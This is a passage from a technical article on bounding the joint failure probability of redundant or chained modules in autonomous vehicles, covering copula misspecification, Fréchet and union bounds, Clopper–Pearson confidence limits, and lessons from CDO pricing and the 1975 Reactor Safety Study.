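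Assuming independence in the redundant example can lead an analyst to greatly underestimate joint misses. Suppose that each detector misses 1 in 10,000 obstacles, that their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and that there are no false alarms. Over 100 million obstacles, both miss about 6,000, and each misses another 4,000 that the other reports. The log contains only the obstacles that at least one detector reported. An analyst who assumes independence estimates the number missing from the log as $4{,}000\times4{,}000$ divided by the 99,986,000 that both reported, which is 0.16. The analyst would also estimate that each detector misses only 0.4 in 10,000. More driving would narrow the uncertainty around these estimates without correcting them.

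Kryda, Qiu and colleagues later tested the model on recordings from the self-driving company Waymo, in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023). They converted lists of detected objects into yes-or-no records of whether an area was occupied, and fitted the model to these records. Their estimates of the sensors' reliabilities were close, but not robust to changes in the method's parameters. This is a serious weakness for the intended use, because a team without a reference truth cannot tell which settings give close estimates.

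### What each kind of extra information assumes

Near-misses give the most information per run. Suppose a team records 10,000 demands and counts how often both errors are among the worst 10%, and how often both are among the worst 1%. Under the Gaussian copula, the expected counts are 324 and 13, a 25-fold drop. If joint exceedances fall by the same factor at each further tenfold step, the estimated joint miss probability at one in 10,000 is 0.0000021, close to the true 0.0000023. Under the Student-t copula, the expected counts are 384 and 29, and the estimate is 0.000016 against a true 0.000026. This method is Ledford and Tawn's formula with $L$ held constant. It needs a small fraction of the runs that counting joint misses would take, but the estimate varies with the cube of the smaller count, so seeing 17 events where 13 were expected more than doubles it.

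Extrapolation also assumes that a miss is a larger version of an ordinary error, but a frozen camera image can cause a miss without smaller errors first. Common errors may also be less correlated than rare ones. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. For networks with separate training data and different architectures, the error correlation on photographs was 0.23 in the most uncertain group and 0.99 in the most confident one. Errors are presumably rarest where the networks are confident, so a correlation measured on common errors would have been far too low there. However, some of those rare errors may be wrongly labelled images, which every good network "fails" at once, and these would raise the correlation.

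A team can also test in the conditions where joint failures are most likely. In the camera and radar example, both sensors fail in about 1 in 91,000 ordinary runs but in 1 in 5,000 rainy ones. Seeing a joint failure with 95% probability takes about 270,000 ordinary runs or 15,000 rainy ones. To estimate the overall rate by multiplying the rainy-weather rate by the frequency of rain, the team must know that frequency and assume that joint failures in dry weather are negligible. Checking a dry-weather rate of one in a million would again take three million runs. Berk and colleagues see the same limit in proving-ground tests, where engineers must already know and be able to measure the conditions that matter, and can only partly account for how they interact. Simulation makes it easier to do many runs, but its joint failures are only as realistic as its models of rain, dirt and glare. In 2018,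 Berk and colleagues knew of no comprehensive simulation method for validating perception.

Engineers can include expert judgement as a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe before the test. Suppose an engineer expects the second detector to repeat 5% of the first's misses, and gives this belief the weight of 20 observed misses. In a test of 200,000 demands, the first detector misses 20 and the second catches them all. The estimate falls from 5% to 2.5%. If the engineer had given the belief the weight of 200 misses, the estimate would fall only to 4.5%. Without a prior, 20 catches out of 20 show only, with 95% confidence, that the second detector repeats at most 14% of the first's misses.

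Priors meant to be neutral also affect the answer. Berk and colleagues calculate 19.2 million hours for a single sensor using the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when nothing is known in advance. Another weak prior they mention gives 30 million hours, the same as a conventional significance test.

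## What a wrong dependence model costs

When joint failures are scarce, the confidence interval around an estimate is wide, which shows how little the team knows. More testing narrows the interval, but the calculation assumes the dependence model is correct. If the true joint distribution lies outside the fitted family, the interval narrows around the wrong value.

### A confidence bound that excludes the truth

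Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a theorem about the effect of a wrong dependence model when a team wants a lower bound on the probability that all its modules succeed.

1. Record how often each module succeeds and how often each pair succeeds together.
2. Fit a family of models, such as the one-factor Gaussian copula, to those frequencies, and calculate the probability that all modules succeed in the fitted model.
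3. Draw many random samples from the recorded runs, with replacement, refit the model to each sample, and report a low percentile of the results as the lower bound. Statisticians call this the bootstrap.

Let $R_F$ be the value that the fitted model approaches as the data grow, $R^*$ the true probability, and $\Delta=R_F-R^*$ the gap between them. With $n$ runs, the lower bound $\hat L_n$ lies below $R_F$ by a margin that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The gap does not shrink, because it depends only on the family. If $\Delta$ is positive, the margin eventually becomes smaller than the gap, and then

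$$P(\hat L_n\le R^*)\to0.$$

A nominal 95% confidence bound ends up almost certainly false. The bootstrap correctly measures how much the fitted value varies from sample to sample, but that variation doesn't show whether the family contains the truth. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is ordinary misspecification bias and claim only their explicit example of it as new.

In the example, three modules each succeed with probability $p=0.6$, and every pair succeeds together with probability $q=0.465$. The one-factor Gaussian copula gives each module a hidden, normally distributed score that combines a shared part with a part of its own, and a module succeeds if its score stays below a limit. With a correlation of 0.64 between the scores, this model matches $p$ and $q$ exactly and predicts that all three succeed with probability 0.392.

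Other distributions match them too. If all three succeed with probability $t$, each pair succeeds without the third with probability $q-t$, and each module succeeds alone with probability $p-2q+t$. The last probability cannot be negative, so $t$ can be as low as $2q-p=0.330$.

| Modules that succeed | Gaussian copula | Lowest possible value of $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.392 | 0.330 |
| Exactly two | 0.219 | 0.404 |
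| Exactly one | 0.185 | 0 |
| None | 0.204 | 0.265 |

If the last column is the truth, the copula understates the failure probability by 0.062 for both a chain (0.608 instead of 0.670) and three redundant channels (0.204 instead of 0.265). The truth could also lie on the other side, because $t$ can be as high as 0.465. The copula's bound would then be valid but loose.

If the fitted value varies about as much as a simple count of successes would, the bootstrap margin is roughly $0.80/\sqrt n$, which falls below the gap after about 170 runs. In the preprint's simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues drew 200 data sets at each of four sample sizes from the distribution in the last column and computed a 95% lower bound from the copula each time. With 250 missions, the smallest size, the bound was true in 36% of the data sets, which agrees with the 170-run estimate. With 2,000 missions, it was true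 in two of 200. As a control, they drew the data from the Gaussian copula itself, and the bound was true in 94% to 96% of data sets at every size. The lower limit from the linear program held in all 1,600 data sets.

An earlier version of the preprint reported a collapse with data drawn from the Gaussian copula. The model is correct for such data, so no collapse should occur, and none appeared in a rerun. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain the mistake in the current version.

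### Pricing mortgage pools with a copula

The Gaussian copula already had a bad reputation from its use in finance. Banks pooled loans or bonds into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold claims on each pool in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first and reach the top one only if a large share of the pool defaults. The pool therefore behaves like a redundant system for the top tranche, whose risk depends heavily on how likely borrowers are to default together.

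In 2000 David X. Li published a model of joint default based on this copula. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the model's history using documents and 114 interviews with people in the market. Oldrich Vasicek had developed the first model of this kind, but David X. Li introduced the idea of a copula, which he took from actuarial science. Credit rating agencies and investment banks' derivatives departments used such models. One of their attractions, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), was that they were quick to compute. Users chose where each tranche began and ended and calculated its default risk.

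An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. Suppose that a very large pool contains similar loans, that each defaults with probability $p$, and that the top tranche loses money if more than 20% of them default. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two loans' hidden scores. Once the shared part of the scores is known, the share of loans that default is fixed, so the tranche loses money exactly when the shared part is bad enough. This happens with probability

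$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.2)}{\sqrt\rho}\right).$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Risk to the top tranche if 5% of loans default on average | Risk if 15% default on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.011% | 17% |
| 0.10 | 0.37% | 23% |
| 0.30 | 4.3% | 27% |

At a default rate of 5%, raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.30 multiplies the risk by about 380. Raising the default rate to 15%, which is an error in the marginals, increases the risk even more.

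According to *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), users estimated the correlation from a short history that covered only a rising housing market, so joint defaults looked very unlikely. When the housing bubble burst, the formula lost its predictive power. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* reports that financial institutions wrote off $420 billion of CDO value, about two thirds of the $621 billion issued. These write-offs measure lost value, not how far joint defaults exceeded the model's predictions.

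Salmon (2009) blamed the Gaussian copula formula in the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, arguing that it had become so entrenched, and made so much money, that people largely ignored warnings about its limits. Scholars mostly spread the blame more widely. MacKenzie and Spears accept that the copula was implicated but write that Salmon's argument needs qualifying. People interviewed after a crisis have reasons to shift blame, but MacKenzie and Spears conducted 29 of their 114 interviews before summer 2007. In their companion paper, *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (2014), they conclude that the modellers did not accept the outputs uncritically, and that some were highly critical of the copula.

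*Credit models and the crisis* (2009) points to an early warning about copulas, a 2006 London conference hosted by Merrill Lynch that led to the book *Credit Correlation: Life After Copulas*. Its own alternative models, published in 2006, already gave noticeable probability to very large losses. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of mathematics in finance, suggests that the bad publicity for David X. Li may be misplaced, because research on credit models is much broader than his formula. *A la Carte of Correlation Models* (2010) says only that mispricing could be one cause of the losses on synthetic CDOs, which consist of credit insurance contracts instead of loans.

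None of this evidence shows how much of the harm came from the choice of copula family and how much from its inputs. The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, so it would have understated extreme joint defaults even with a well-estimated correlation. But a copula with tail dependence, fitted to the same good years with the same low default rates, would probably have made the top tranches look safe too.

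### The geometric mean in the Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers had run into the same problem in the 1970s, when they had to estimate how often redundant safety equipment fails together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, estimated the probability and consequences of reactor accidents. To account for common-cause failures, it used what critics called the square-root bounding model. The analysts calculated the failure probability with an optimistic model and a pessimistic one. They treated the two results as symmetrically placed on a log-normal distribution and took their geometric mean, which is the midpoint on the logarithmic scale.

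Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, examined the probability that three particular neighbouring control rods in a boiling-water reactor all fail. Operators insert these rods to shut the reactor down. Each rod fails with probability 0.0001, the same as the detectors in the redundant example. The study's optimistic model assumed independence. Its pessimistic model assumed that when one rod fails, all three fail only 1% of the time, which is far from full dependence.

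| Method | Probability that all three rods fail |
|---|---|
| Independence (the study's lower model) | $10^{-12}$ |
| Geometric mean (the study's answer) | $10^{-9}$ |
| Arithmetic mean of the two models | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| 1% of failures shared (the study's upper model) | $10^{-6}$ |
| Fréchet upper limit | $10^{-4}$ |

The study's answer is 1,000 times lower than the estimate from its own pessimistic model, which corresponds to a beta factor of 1%, the bottom of the usual range for well-designed equipment. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They found the independent model's estimate absurdly low, and saw no reason why the two models should lie symmetrically around the truth or why the distribution should be log-normal. With a normal distribution, the answer would have been about 500 times higher.

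The midpoint also hides risk because the geometric mean is the median of a log-normal distribution, and the mean can be far larger. If the two models marked the distribution's 5% and 95% points, the mean would be about $7\times10^{-6}$, above even the pessimistic model's estimate. An assessor who wants the average risk over this uncertainty needs the mean.

Lewis and colleagues also cited operating experience. A test at a reactor in Germany found the whole shutdown system inoperable, the only such event in 659 reactor-years. From this they estimated that the system fails about 6 times in 100,000 demands, four to five times the study's figure. A single event is weak evidence, because even if the study's figure were right, the chance of at least one such event in that time would be about one in five.

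The group judged the study's basic method sound and wanted the regulator to use it more widely. It could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because the study also left out some things that reduce risk, such as operators' ability to improvise. But the group was certain that the study understated its uncertainty, and it listed the control rods among the places where the arbitrary model had hidden this uncertainty. Where data are lacking, Lewis and colleagues prefer bounds to a single number, if the bounds are narrow enough to be useful.

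### One fault that nobody listed

The most important failures in the Reactor Safety Study included human errors repeated across redundant equipment. *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) describes an operator who tests three pumps in sequence and leaves all three discharge valves closed, and a person who miscalibrates three sets of instruments. Such errors make component failures dependent even when no physical condition links the components.

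The camera and radar from the rain example could have the same weakness if a technician recalibrates both in one visit. The Bayesian network for that example has rain as its only shared cause, and puts the probability that both sensors fail in a run at 0.000011. Suppose that a calibration mistake disables both sensors in a share $f$ of runs, whatever the weather. Suppose also that each sensor's total failure rate in each kind of weather stays as it was, so that separate tests of the sensors give the same results as before. If the camera fails with probability $a$ in some kind of weather and the radar with probability $b$, then both fail there with probability

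$$f+\frac{(a-f)(b-f)}{1-f}.$$

The first term covers the runs with the mistake, and the second covers the rest, in which the sensors fail independently at slightly lower rates. Weighting rainy and dry runs as before gives the following totals.

| Calibration mistake disables both sensors in | Both fail, per 10 million runs | Multiple of the network's figure |
|---|---|---|
| No runs | 110 | 1 |
| 1 run in 100,000 | 209 | 1.9 |
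| 1 run in 10,000 | 1,106 | 10 |
| 1 run in 2,000 | 5,095 | 47 |

A fault that occurs in one run in 10,000 accounts for only 5% of camera failures and 7% of radar failures, but it multiplies the joint failure probability by ten. The Fréchet upper bound of 14,500 per 10 million holds in every row.

The network would also lead an operator to the wrong remedy. According to its tables, 91% of joint failures happen in rain, so the operator would expect to avoid nearly all of them by parking the vehicles on wet days. If the calibration mistake affects one run in 10,000, only 13% of joint failures happen in rain. On dry days, both sensors would fail in about 101 runs per million, rather than the one per million that the network predicts.

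Joint testing would take many runs to reveal this. About a third of 10,000-run tests would contain no joint failure. One joint failure would be only weak evidence against the network, because about 10% of such tests would contain at least one even if the network were right.

The omission is harmless for a chain that needs both sensors. The network gives a probability of 0.00339 that at least one sensor fails, and the true probability is 0.00329 once the calibration mistake is included.

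### A visible cost and a hidden one

Suppose the camera and radar are redundant, and the safety target is at most 20 joint failures per million runs. The Fréchet limit is 1,450 per million, so a team that relies on it cannot claim to meet the target and has to run joint tests, add a different kind of sensor or restrict where the vehicle drives. These measures cost money and reduce performance, but everyone involved knows why they are needed. A team that relies on the network calculates 11 per million and approves the vehicle. If calibration mistakes happen in one run in 10,000, the true figure is 111 per million, and nothing in the team's documents shows this.

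Bhardwaj and colleagues design their certification procedure around this asymmetry. It uses the linear program unless the user states that all the modules ran together on the same missions, in which case it uses the tighter direct count. Omitting this statement when it is true leaves the bound valid but looser than necessary, whereas making it when it is false produces an unsound bound, and the error cannot be detected from the pass-or-fail records.

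A loose bound can do hidden harm too. A developer who has to justify every component by its effect on the Fréchet limit may leave out a second detector that would probably prevent accidents. A team may also return to the estimate the bound was meant to replace if the bound is too loose to use. Lewis and colleagues recommend bounds, but they call the study's lower model useless because it was so far from any plausible value.

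A wrong model can also overstate risk, as the independence assumption did for the chain in the handoff experiment. But people tend to question a model that is too pessimistic, because it blocks something they want to do. They are less likely to question one that is too optimistic, because it lets them go ahead.

### What modellers can do about it

Modellers reply that these examples are arguments against using a model carelessly. One remedy is sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result under changed assumptions. In the rain example, a team can add an unnamed shared fault to the network and raise its frequency until the claim fails. The target of 20 per million holds only if such a fault disables both sensors in fewer than about one run in 110,000. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes about 330,000 runs without such a fault. The team can either do that testing or support the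 claim with other evidence, such as separate calibration of the two sensors by different people.

The Reactor Safety Study could have done the same with its upper model, where raising the shared portion from 1% to 10% would have raised the upper figure from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$. Lewis and colleagues recommend varying the method of calculation in this way and carrying the uncertainty through every later stage. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* goes further and proposes sensitivity auditing, on the view that when the stakes are high, people should also openly question the values and position of everyone involved, including the scientists.

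Sensitivity analysis tests only the changes that someone thinks to make. Including an unnamed shared fault is a useful default because it represents any cause that disables both channels, but it does not represent a cause that makes both somewhat less reliable.

Another remedy is to check the model against data not used to fit it. The distribution in Bhardwaj and colleagues' example matches the Gaussian copula only in the marginals and pairs. If all three modules ran on the same 250 missions, the copula would predict about 46 missions in which exactly one module succeeds, and the other distribution would produce none, so comparing the full patterns would expose the error. However, a team with those records can count successes directly and does not need the copula. The model is most useful when the modules have never run together or fail together too rarely to count, which is also when the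 check is hardest.

Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use the fitted model only as a diagnostic. Their procedure reports the copula's figure beside the bound from the linear program but never certifies the copula's figure. A large difference between the two suggests that the team could gain by measuring more. In their example, the program guarantees an all-success probability of 0.330 and the copula gives 0.392, so it would be worth testing all three modules together. If that test gave a figure near 0.392, the team could use the measurement to justify claiming most of the difference. In the rain example, the team could compare the network's 11 joint failures per million runs with the Fréchet limit of 1,450 to see how much of its safety claim depends on the assumption that it has listed every shared cause.

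## Combining confidence levels with failure probabilities

The union bound and the Fréchet bounds need no dependence model, but they do need each module's failure probability, which a team can only estimate from a finite number of tests. By chance, a module that fails fairly often may pass every test. A tested guarantee therefore has two numbers, a bound on the failure probability and a confidence level, and combining guarantees requires combining both.

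### The bound and the chance that it is false

The first number, $\epsilon$, bounds how often the module fails. The second, $\delta$, is the probability that the test procedure produces a false bound, so the confidence level is $1-\delta$. Vin and colleagues call a procedure sound at confidence $c$ if, over many repetitions of the whole test, at least a fraction $c$ of its bounds are true.

Module failures are spread over many runs, whereas a false bound on the failure probability arises once, at test time, and then applies to every vehicle that carries the module.

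The standard way to get both numbers from pass-or-fail tests is the Clopper–Pearson limit, published in 1934. If a module fails in $k$ of $n$ independent runs, the upper limit $u$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}u^j(1-u)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the module's failure probability were $u$. The limit $u$ falls below the true failure probability only when the test produces so few failures that the probability of seeing that many or fewer was less than $\delta$. If no run fails, the equation reduces to $(1-u)^n=\delta$, so $u$ is about $\ln(1/\delta)/n$.

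| Failures in 3,000 runs | Observed rate | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 |

Statisticians call the limit exact because its confidence is at least $1-\delta$ for every sample size and every true rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned control policies, rejects the usual normal approximation because its actual confidence drops far below the stated level when failures are rare. When a test has no failures, the approximation gives zero for both the failure rate and its uncertainty. The exact limit still requires independent runs with the same failure probability, so 3,000 consecutive frames from one drive do not count as 3,000 runs.

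With no failures, cutting $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.005 takes 77% more tests for the same $\epsilon$, whereas cutting $\epsilon$ tenfold at the same $\delta$ takes ten times as many.

### Adding both numbers

Suppose that testing module $i$ gives an upper bound $\epsilon_i$ on its failure probability, with error rate $\delta_i$. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one bound is false is at most $\delta_1+\dots+\delta_n$. If all the bounds are true, the same inequality limits the system's failure probability to $\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_n$. This system bound therefore has an error rate of at most $\delta_1+\dots+\delta_n$.

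If three module bounds each have 95% confidence, the combined system bound is guaranteed only 85% confidence. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns against the common mistake of treating separate 95% intervals as jointly 95% confident. Thirteen such intervals are all correct only about 51% of the time if their errors are independent, and without that assumption the guarantee is only 35%. To be 95% confident in all thirteen, a team must widen each interval from ±1.96 to ±2.89 standard deviations.

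If the team tests each module on its own independently drawn runs, the errors in the bounds are independent and the confidence levels multiply. For three modules at 95%, the confidence in the system bound is then 85.7%, instead of the 85% given by the union bound.

Testing two modules independently does not make their failures independent. If one team tests a detector on 3,000 scenes and another team tests a second detector on 3,000 separately drawn scenes, the tests can be independent even if both detectors always miss the same obstacles. The composition rule of Vin and colleagues combines success bounds $p_1$ and $p_2$, with confidence $c_1$ and $c_2$, into a success bound of $p_1+p_2-1$ with confidence $c_1c_2$. It adds the failure probabilities, which is valid even if the failures are dependent, and multiplies the confidence levels, which relies on the tests being independent.

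The rule assumes that each piece of evidence comes from an independent procedure, but their tool also lets one simulated run count as evidence for every contract, which can violate this assumption. If two modules rarely fail in the same run, a sample with too few failures of one tends to have more failures of the other. At least one of the two bounds is then false more often than the product allows. Using $1-\delta_1-\delta_2$ instead doesn't require independence, and with 99.9% confidence in each bound, it lowers the combined confidence by only one in a million.

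### Independent tests of dependent modules

Hryniewicz (2009), in *Confidence bounds for the reliability of a system from subsystem data*, simulated systems whose elements are tested independently but do not fail independently. The classical method he examined computes an exact confidence limit for each element and puts the limits into the formula for independent failures. He modeled the dependence in two-element systems with either a Clayton or a Gumbel copula, both with a Kendall's tau of 0.5, and checked how often bounds with a nominal 90% confidence were true.

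For redundant systems, the classical bounds held far less than 90% of the time, and he called them useless for these systems. For series systems, the bounds were already too cautious under independence, where their actual confidence was close to 100%, and positive dependence makes a series system even more reliable. The sign of the covariance predicts the direction of both errors, and careful sampling of each module did not prevent them.

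Hryniewicz proposed a simpler rule for redundant systems, which uses the smallest of the channels' upper limits as the system's limit. This is the Fréchet upper bound with estimated marginals, and it held at least 90% of the time under both copulas in his simulations. The simulations did not include the worst case, in which two equally reliable channels always fail together. The smaller limit is then valid only if both limits are, which happens as little as 81% of the time when the tests are independent. A team can avoid this loss of confidence by choosing the channel before the tests or by splitting the error rate between the channels.

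His simple rule for series systems is to use the limit of the weakest element. It kept its 90% confidence with the Clayton copula even in tests with more than five expected failures, but with the Gumbel copula only in tests with up to about two.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose that perception, planning and control each pass 3,000 independent tests without a failure, and that the team wants 95% confidence in the system bound. Each module gets a third of the 5% error rate, so the upper limit on its failure probability is $\ln(60)/3000\approx0.00136$. The system bound is three times that, 0.0041. If the team had instead run the whole pipeline 3,000 times without a failure, it could have used the full 5% for a single limit of $\ln(20)/3000\approx0.0010$.

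Adding three limits accounts for a factor of 3, and splitting the error rate accounts for another factor of 1.37. To reach 0.0010 this way, the team would need about 12,300 failure-free tests of each module.

Most of this cost comes from the way the limits are combined, because the sum allows every module to be as bad as its own limit at the same time. Three modules that each failed with probability 0.00136 would pass all 9,000 tests only once in 216,000 attempts. The team can bound the sum $S$ of the three failure probabilities directly instead. The probability that all the tests pass is

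$$\prod_{i=1}^{3}(1-p_i)^{3000}\le e^{-3000S},$$

which is below 5% if $S$ exceeds 0.0010. With 95% confidence, $S$ is therefore at most 0.0010, and by Boole's inequality so is the system's failure probability, however the failures are related. Only the tests have to be independent. Hryniewicz credits Mirnyi and Solovev with the corresponding formula for series systems with independent elements, in which the limit for the whole system equals that of its least-tested element.

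The exact calculation is harder when some tests fail. But if failures are rare and every module has the same number of tests, here 3,000, the total number of failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $3000S$, so the team can pool the failures and compute one limit. Suppose the tests of each module in the series example give the expected 30, 12 and 3 failures, and 3,000 runs of the whole pipeline give 34.

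| Method, 95% confidence | No failures | Series example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for each module, then add | 0.0041 | 0.025 |
| One limit on the pooled failures | 0.0010 | 0.019 |
| One limit on end-to-end runs | 0.0010 | 0.015 |

In the series example, ignoring dependence overestimates the true failure probability of 0.0114 by 0.0036. Estimating the marginals from 3,000 tests each and summing their confidence limits adds another 0.010. A team in this position gains more by using its tests better, or by running more of them, than by modeling dependence.

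End-to-end runs are not always possible. Hryniewicz considers a system still at the design stage, when its parts exist but the whole does not. A supplier may deliver a module with its limit and confidence level but not the test counts, which also rules out pooling. The team must restart end-to-end runs whenever it replaces a module.

### Skipping tests that a proof makes unnecessary

Separate evidence can work better than end-to-end testing when some of it requires no test runs. In the braking example from Vin and colleagues, a machine-checked proof covers 35% of the simulated scenes, given the sensor manufacturers' guarantees. The tool can identify these scenes from their starting conditions, so it counts them as passes and uses all its simulation time on the rest. Vin and colleagues also assume that full braking slows the car as specified in 99% of runs, with 99.9% confidence.

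| Case study, eight hours of simulation | Testing without the guarantees | With the guarantees | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone in wind | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

The percentages are lower bounds on the probability that the system meets its specification. The 99.8% in the first row is the product of two 99.9% confidence levels, one for the assumption about the brakes and one for the perception tests.

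In the drone study, 53% of the scenes need no simulation, so the same amount of time covers about 2.1 times as many scenes. The bound on the failure probability fell by almost the same factor, from 0.39% to 0.19%, which suggests that the improvement came from the larger sample.

Both calculations treat the manufacturers' guarantees as certain. If the drone's sensors failed to meet their specifications in 0.2% of the skipped scenes, and each of these cases were unsafe, the true failure probability could be 0.1 percentage points higher than the tests allow for, which is more than half of the stated bound.

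### Unequal shares and repeated use of the data

The modules do not have to share the error rate equally. With no failures and $n_i$ tests of module $i$, the sum of the limits is smallest when each share $\delta_i$ is proportional to $1/n_i$, so the least-tested module gets the largest share. Suppose perception has 1,000 tests, planning 3,000 and control 100,000. Splitting a total error rate of 5% equally gives a system bound of 0.0055, and the best split gives 0.0048. The team has to fix the shares before seeing the results.

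Teams can also divide the permitted failure probability unequally. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) observe that perception errors depend on the vehicle's state, for instance because camera images blur at high speed. Their method divides the possible states into regions, gives each region its own share of the failure probability, and uses a genetic algorithm to find a division that keeps the error bounds tight. For a simulated car on a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, the resulting sets of reachable states were much smaller than those from an earlier method whose error bounds varied only with time.

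The error rate also has to cover every quantity that a model estimates. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) build a filter that blocks unsafe actions by a vehicle with learned perception. For each true state, they put a Clopper–Pearson interval around the probability of each perception output. The filter's safety guarantee applies only if all the intervals are correct, and the union bound gives the confidence that they are. If 100 upper confidence limits share a 5% error rate equally, a limit based on no observed events is about 2.5 times as high as it would be with the full 5%.

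A team that records all its modules in the same runs can still add the error rates of their confidence bounds, because Boole's inequality does not require independent tests. Repeated testing on the same data is more dangerous. If a team tries 20 versions of a planner on the same 3,000 scenes and releases one that never failed, it has had 20 chances to obtain a false bound. Each version may therefore use only a twentieth of the error rate, which raises the upper confidence limit on the failure probability from 0.0010 to 0.0020.

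### Average pipelines and the deployed one

Conformal prediction guarantees often hold only on average. For example, a stage's probability of missing the correct answer may be at most 5% when averaged over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. Li separates this marginal risk from the realised-chain risk, which is the failure probability of the one pipeline the team has calibrated and deployed. Adding the stages' 5% limits bounds the marginal risk but not the realised-chain risk.

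With 999 calibration runs and continuous scores, the actual miss probability of a single stage with a 5% limit varies between calibrations, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. It exceeds 5% in about half of all calibrations and 6.2% in about one in twenty.

Li bounds the deployed pipeline's risk by fixing the pipeline and then testing it on runs that were not used to set its thresholds. Li's modular certificate then holds with confidence $1-\delta_p-\delta_q$, even if its limits on failure rates and on overlaps come from the same runs, where $\delta_p$ and $\delta_q$ are the error rates of those two sets of limits. If a supplier guarantees only the average risk over calibrations, Markov's inequality gives a weak bound on the real risk. For example, a pipeline whose average risk is at most 10% has a real risk of 50% or more in at most one calibration in five.

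### Certificates by tier

Bhardwaj and colleagues sort their methods into tiers by the evidence behind them. Tier 0 is the Clopper–Pearson limit on end-to-end runs, Tier 1 is the linear program, and Tier 2 is the fitted copula.

In Tier 1, the intervals share the 5% error rate, so measuring more frequencies can weaken the guarantee. In the four-worker tests, reserving shares of the error rate for the four triples in advance lowered the guarantee based on single workers and pairs from 0.2455 to 0.2357. With those shares reserved, adding the triples later can only improve the guarantee.

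Either of the first two tiers can give the higher lower bound, depending on the case. A team that computes both at 95% confidence and reports the higher one can claim only 90% confidence. It can claim 95% if it computes each bound at 97.5%, which splits the 5% error rate equally between them.

### Stopping whenever the result looks good

All these limits assume that the team fixed the number of tests in advance. A team that recalculates a 95% limit after every run and stops once the limit is low enough to satisfy it will report false bounds more than 5% of the time. Vin and colleagues' tool avoids this by fixing the number of simulations beforehand. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a certificate that lets the team stop at any time.

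The method works like a series of bets against the claim that the system succeeds with probability at most $p_0$. The wealth starts at 1. After each run, the method multiplies it by

$$1+\lambda(y-p_0),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\lambda$, the size of the bet, lies between 0 and $1/p_0$. If the claim is true, the wealth cannot grow on average. By a 1939 theorem of Jean Ville, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The team certifies the system when the wealth reaches 20, however often it has looked.

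Suppose the team wants to show a failure probability below 0.001, so $p_0=0.999$. With the largest bet, about 3,000 successes in a row are enough, as with the Clopper–Pearson limit, but a single failure wipes out nearly all the wealth. With $\lambda=0.5$, the team needs about 6,000 successes, and each failure adds about 1,400 to that number. In the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the average time to certification ranged from 14.6 to 403.9 missions depending on the bet, and the false-certificate rate stayed below 5% for every bet.

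The method is presented as needing no independence assumption, but it does require the success probability of the next run to be at most $p_0$ given everything seen so far, not only on average. In one counterexample, a single coin toss decides whether every run succeeds or every run fails. Each run succeeds with probability one half, yet the method certifies a success rate above one half with probability 50% instead of 5%. A test campaign run in a single spell of good weather has a milder form of the same problem.

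The certificate also stays in force after the team issues it. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked that their software kept a certificate through 340 consecutive failures, as the theorem permits. The evidence shows only that the success probability exceeded $p_0$ at some point during the tests, so a team whose modules or roads may change needs a separate monitor. The method also needs end-to-end runs, because the bets are on the outcome of the whole system.
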